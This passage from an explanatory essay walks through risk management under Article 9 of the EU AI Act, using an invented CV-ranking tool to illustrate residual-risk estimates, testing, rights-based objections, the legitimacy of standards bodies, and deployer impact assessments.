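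The probability of drift is harder to estimate, because it depends on events such as a supplier's software update. The provider can still calculate the effect of such an event. If an update to the program that reads CVs had the same effect at every employer as the new application form had at one, group B's rate would rise from 12% to 18% and the yearly number from 360 to 540.

The provider can describe severity in words. Losing one interview is usually a limited harm, but it is more serious if the applicant is unemployed or if the same tool rejects them at one employer after another. The draft lists job loss among the circumstances that can make people vulnerable.

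The entries for the three scenarios might look like this. All figures are invented and refer to qualified applicants from group B.

| Scenario | Hazard | Hazardous situation | Harm and right affected | Estimate before controls | Main control | Residual risk | Monitoring trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Only 5% of training applications come from group B, all from one country | Employers rely on unreliable scores | Lost interviews; non-discrimination | 720 wrongful rejections a year (24%) | 2,500 new applications from group B for training | 360 a year (12%) | An employer recruits in a country or for a kind of job that the test did not cover |
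| Historical bias | Labels record recruiters' unfair rejections | Employers follow a ranking that repeats them | Lost interviews at many employers; non-discrimination | 720 to 1,632 a year, including those above | New labels from blind reviews and work samples | Part of the same 360 | New labels pass over a larger share of qualified people in group B than in group A |
| Drift | An update stops the CV reader from recognising foreign diplomas | Employers rely on scores that have become wrong | Lost interviews that nobody notices; non-discrimination and effective remedy | A rise from 360 to 540 a year (18%) | A test of every update on stored applications | About 45 more people for each quarter that a missed fault lasts | At least 26 qualified people in a random sample of 133 rejected applications |

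Group A has 560 wrongful rejections in both of the first two rows. After the repairs, the total for both groups is 920 instead of 1,280.

The first two rows share a residual risk because the final test cannot separate their causes. The system may rank a qualified nurse with a foreign diploma too low because the data contained few people like her, because recruiters used to reject them, or both. Adding the two rows together would therefore count her case twice.

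The quarterly blind reviews provide the trigger for drift. At the old error rate, a sample of 133 rejected applications from group B should contain about 19 from qualified people. It would contain 26 or more by chance about once in 23 quarters. If the error rate rises to 18%, the sample should contain about 29.

### The order of the measures

Article 9(5) gives priority to design measures. Here, these include new data and better labels, which prevent 360 wrongful rejections a year, and a check that stops the tool from scoring applications when an employer's form contains unrecognised fields.

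Controls for the remaining risk come only after that. The provider could require recruiters to read every application just below the cut-off. Suppose a quarter of the 360 people are in that range and recruiters recognise two-thirds of them as qualified. The check would then bring 60 people back into consideration. The provider should leave the residual risk at 360 until a test shows that recruiters do recognise these applicants. In the health study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors could correct a biased score but corrected little of the bias.

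Information for employers comes last. Under the final part of Article 9(5), as reproduced by the European Commission, the provider must consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have. A small employer is unlikely to have a statistician on staff, so telling it to call the provider if 26 or more of 133 rejected applicants turn out to be qualified is more useful than giving it a formula for a confidence interval.

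Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how measures for different requirements affect one another. For example, detailed logs make drift easier to find, but they also store more personal data about rejected applicants. Measuring error rates by ethnicity creates a similar conflict.

Paragraph 3 excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce, such as those from an employer's choice of where to advertise. Risks from the employer's choice of application form probably belong in the file, since the provider can make the tool detect a new form. A provider should record why it left a risk out, because otherwise it could easily use the paragraph to excuse omitting any risk that is difficult to address.

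### Testing

Under Article 9(6), the provider must test the system both to identify the most suitable measures and to ensure that it performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. These two aims need separate data. Suppose the provider builds ten versions of the tool, none of which meets the five-point limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be about 40%. Versions tested on the same applicants tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance would be lower, but the provider should still choose a version using one set of applicants and test it once on another.

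Paragraph 7 allows testing in real-world conditions under Article 60, which sets safeguards such as informed consent and a normal limit of six months. The provider of the ranking tool could have it score real applications while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. This would reveal problems with an employer's actual form without affecting who gets an interview.

Paragraph 8 requires testing against limits set in advance, at suitable points during development and always before release. With 800 qualified people from each group, the repaired tool fails the five-point limit, because the test cannot rule out a larger gap. The file should record this as a failure. The provider can then improve the tool, test it on many more people or cancel the release. Lowering group B's rate to 10% would spare another 60 people a year and make the test much easier to pass.

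A provider that meets its own limit may still have to reduce the risk further. Article 9(5) requires it to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and, separately, to judge the remaining risk acceptable. If the provider knows a practicable way to get from 12% to 10%, it cannot refuse to use it merely because 12% meets the limit.

The provider must also judge the overall residual risk, which can be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable by itself. For example, the tool may work acceptably for men from group B and women from group A but not for women from group B. An update may also go wrong soon after the provider enters a country where it tested the tool on few people.

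### Can a violation of a right be an acceptable risk?

Many people object to this whole procedure. They argue that a right protects each person, so nobody may offset discrimination against one person with a gain to another, or declare a certain amount of discrimination tolerable.

Companies often score risks by rating probability and severity on short scales and multiplying the two, but the resulting ranking can depend on how they number the levels. Suppose one risk has severity 3 and probability 2, and another has severity 2 and probability 4. The products are 6 and 8, so the second risk looks worse. If the company had numbered its three severity levels 1, 3 and 9 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the same judgements would give products of 18 and 12, and the first risk would look worse.

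Neither the Act nor the draft standard requires this multiplication, though. Both refer to a "combination" of probability and severity, and a provider can combine the two by giving reasons for its risk estimate.

Adding up harm across people is a more serious problem. Suppose a new version lowers group A's false rejection rate from 8% to 5% and raises group B's from 12% to 18%. Total harm falls, from 920 wrongful rejections to 890, but the tool now treats group B much worse, and equality law addresses that unequal treatment. Separate criteria for each group would catch this change, but only because someone had already decided that the total was the wrong thing to measure.

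Lawyers have a reply based on proportionality. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter permits limits on most rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a recognised aim. The draft reflects this by distinguishing absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, where interference is sometimes lawful. The law on indirect discrimination is similar, since it lets an employer justify the rule that causes the disadvantage.

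This reply works for some risks, but it does not turn proportionality into a threshold. A court considering whether a disadvantage was necessary will look at the alternatives. If another available tool selected equally good employees and wrongly rejected only 6% of group B, an employer would struggle to justify one that rejected 12%, even if both met the provider's criteria. The provider also cannot carry out the whole assessment in advance, because employers have different aims and alternatives. The reply does not help with direct discrimination either, which EU law allows in hiring only in a few defined cases, such as a genuine occupational requirement.

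Engineers argue instead that no selection method is free of errors, and that a tool that passes over 12% of the qualified people in group B makes fewer of these errors than recruiters who pass over 40%. A car maker may sell a car although some people will have accidents in it. Legally, an acceptable residual risk means that the product may go on sale, but an injured person can still claim compensation. Similarly, a provider could satisfy Article 9 while a rejected applicant wins a discrimination case against the employer.

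The comparison with car accidents is weaker than it looks because people hurt in an accident know they are injured, while a rejected applicant seldom learns about the error. Court cases will therefore correct far fewer of a ranking tool's mistakes. The tool also disproportionately harms people from one group, which is part of the wrong.

The objection therefore seems right about totals and about direct discrimination. It goes too far if it rules out estimating risks to rights altogether, because without an estimate nobody would know that the tool wrongly rejects 720 people. A reasonable provider would first check whether the law permits the treatment, and use estimates only for treatment that is permitted. The draft standard allows this approach, since its separate annex on rights includes a section on criteria for interferences.

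### Who settles these questions?

Critics also object to who writes the rules. Standards bodies have long experience with products such as brakes and plugs, but their members are not elected and few are experts in fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt discuss the limits of standardisation under the headings of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", which a technical committee has no special authority to interpret.

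In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the AI standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group objected that standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case record, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025). Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still asked the Commission for more transparency, as her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development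 of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported two days later.

A jobseeker would also have to pay to read how a company should judge the risks to her rights, because DIN charges at least €173.40 for the German edition of the risk management draft. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly about toys. The ruling may not cover this draft, because it is not yet a harmonised standard.

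The European Commission can answer that it decides whether a standard has legal effect. According to its *General FAQ*, it checks each finished standard against the Act and publishes the reference only if the standard reflects the law accurately. Standards are also voluntary, so a provider may show compliance in another way.

Despite these safeguards, the company selling the tool, not the standards bodies, would decide how many wrongful rejections are too many, because the draft sets no acceptable levels. For a hiring tool, that company also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so outsiders may not examine its criteria until something has gone wrong.

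It is doubtful that companies would use this freedom well. The 2025 study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, based on interviews in five countries about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, found that people in the field tended to think of data protection and sometimes discrimination, but much less of other rights. In the table above, a provider with such a narrow view would probably fill in "non-discrimination" and miss the applicant's right to an effective remedy. The agency called for clearer guidance and for independent, well-resourced oversight of self-assessments.

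### The deployer's own assessment

Some organisations that use high-risk systems must do their own assessment of the effects on rights. Article 27 of the 2024 Act requires this for most Annex III systems when the user is a public body or a private organisation that provides public services. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that uses the ranking tool would have to do an assessment, while a supermarket chain would not. A private bank would need one for its loan scoring but not for its hiring.

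The deployer carries out this fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. The assessment describes how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected and which specific harms they could suffer. It also sets out how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including how those affected can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of these points, the new assessment adds to it.

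The provider's risk management file covers a product. In it, the provider must rank design ahead of other measures and finally judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The deployer's assessment covers a particular use and has no equivalent order of measures or test of acceptability. The deployer also usually cannot redesign the tool.

But a deployer can see things that the provider's averages don't show. Suppose the council has 400 applicants a year, half of them qualified, and 60% belong to group B instead of the provider's usual 30%. At a false rejection rate of 12%, the tool would wrongly turn down about 14 of the 120 qualified people in group B, twice as many as with the usual mix. If the council mainly recruits nurses with foreign diplomas, the 12% rate may also be wrong. The council can rely on the provider's existing assessment in similar cases, but here it would have to find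 out how the tool treats its own applicants.
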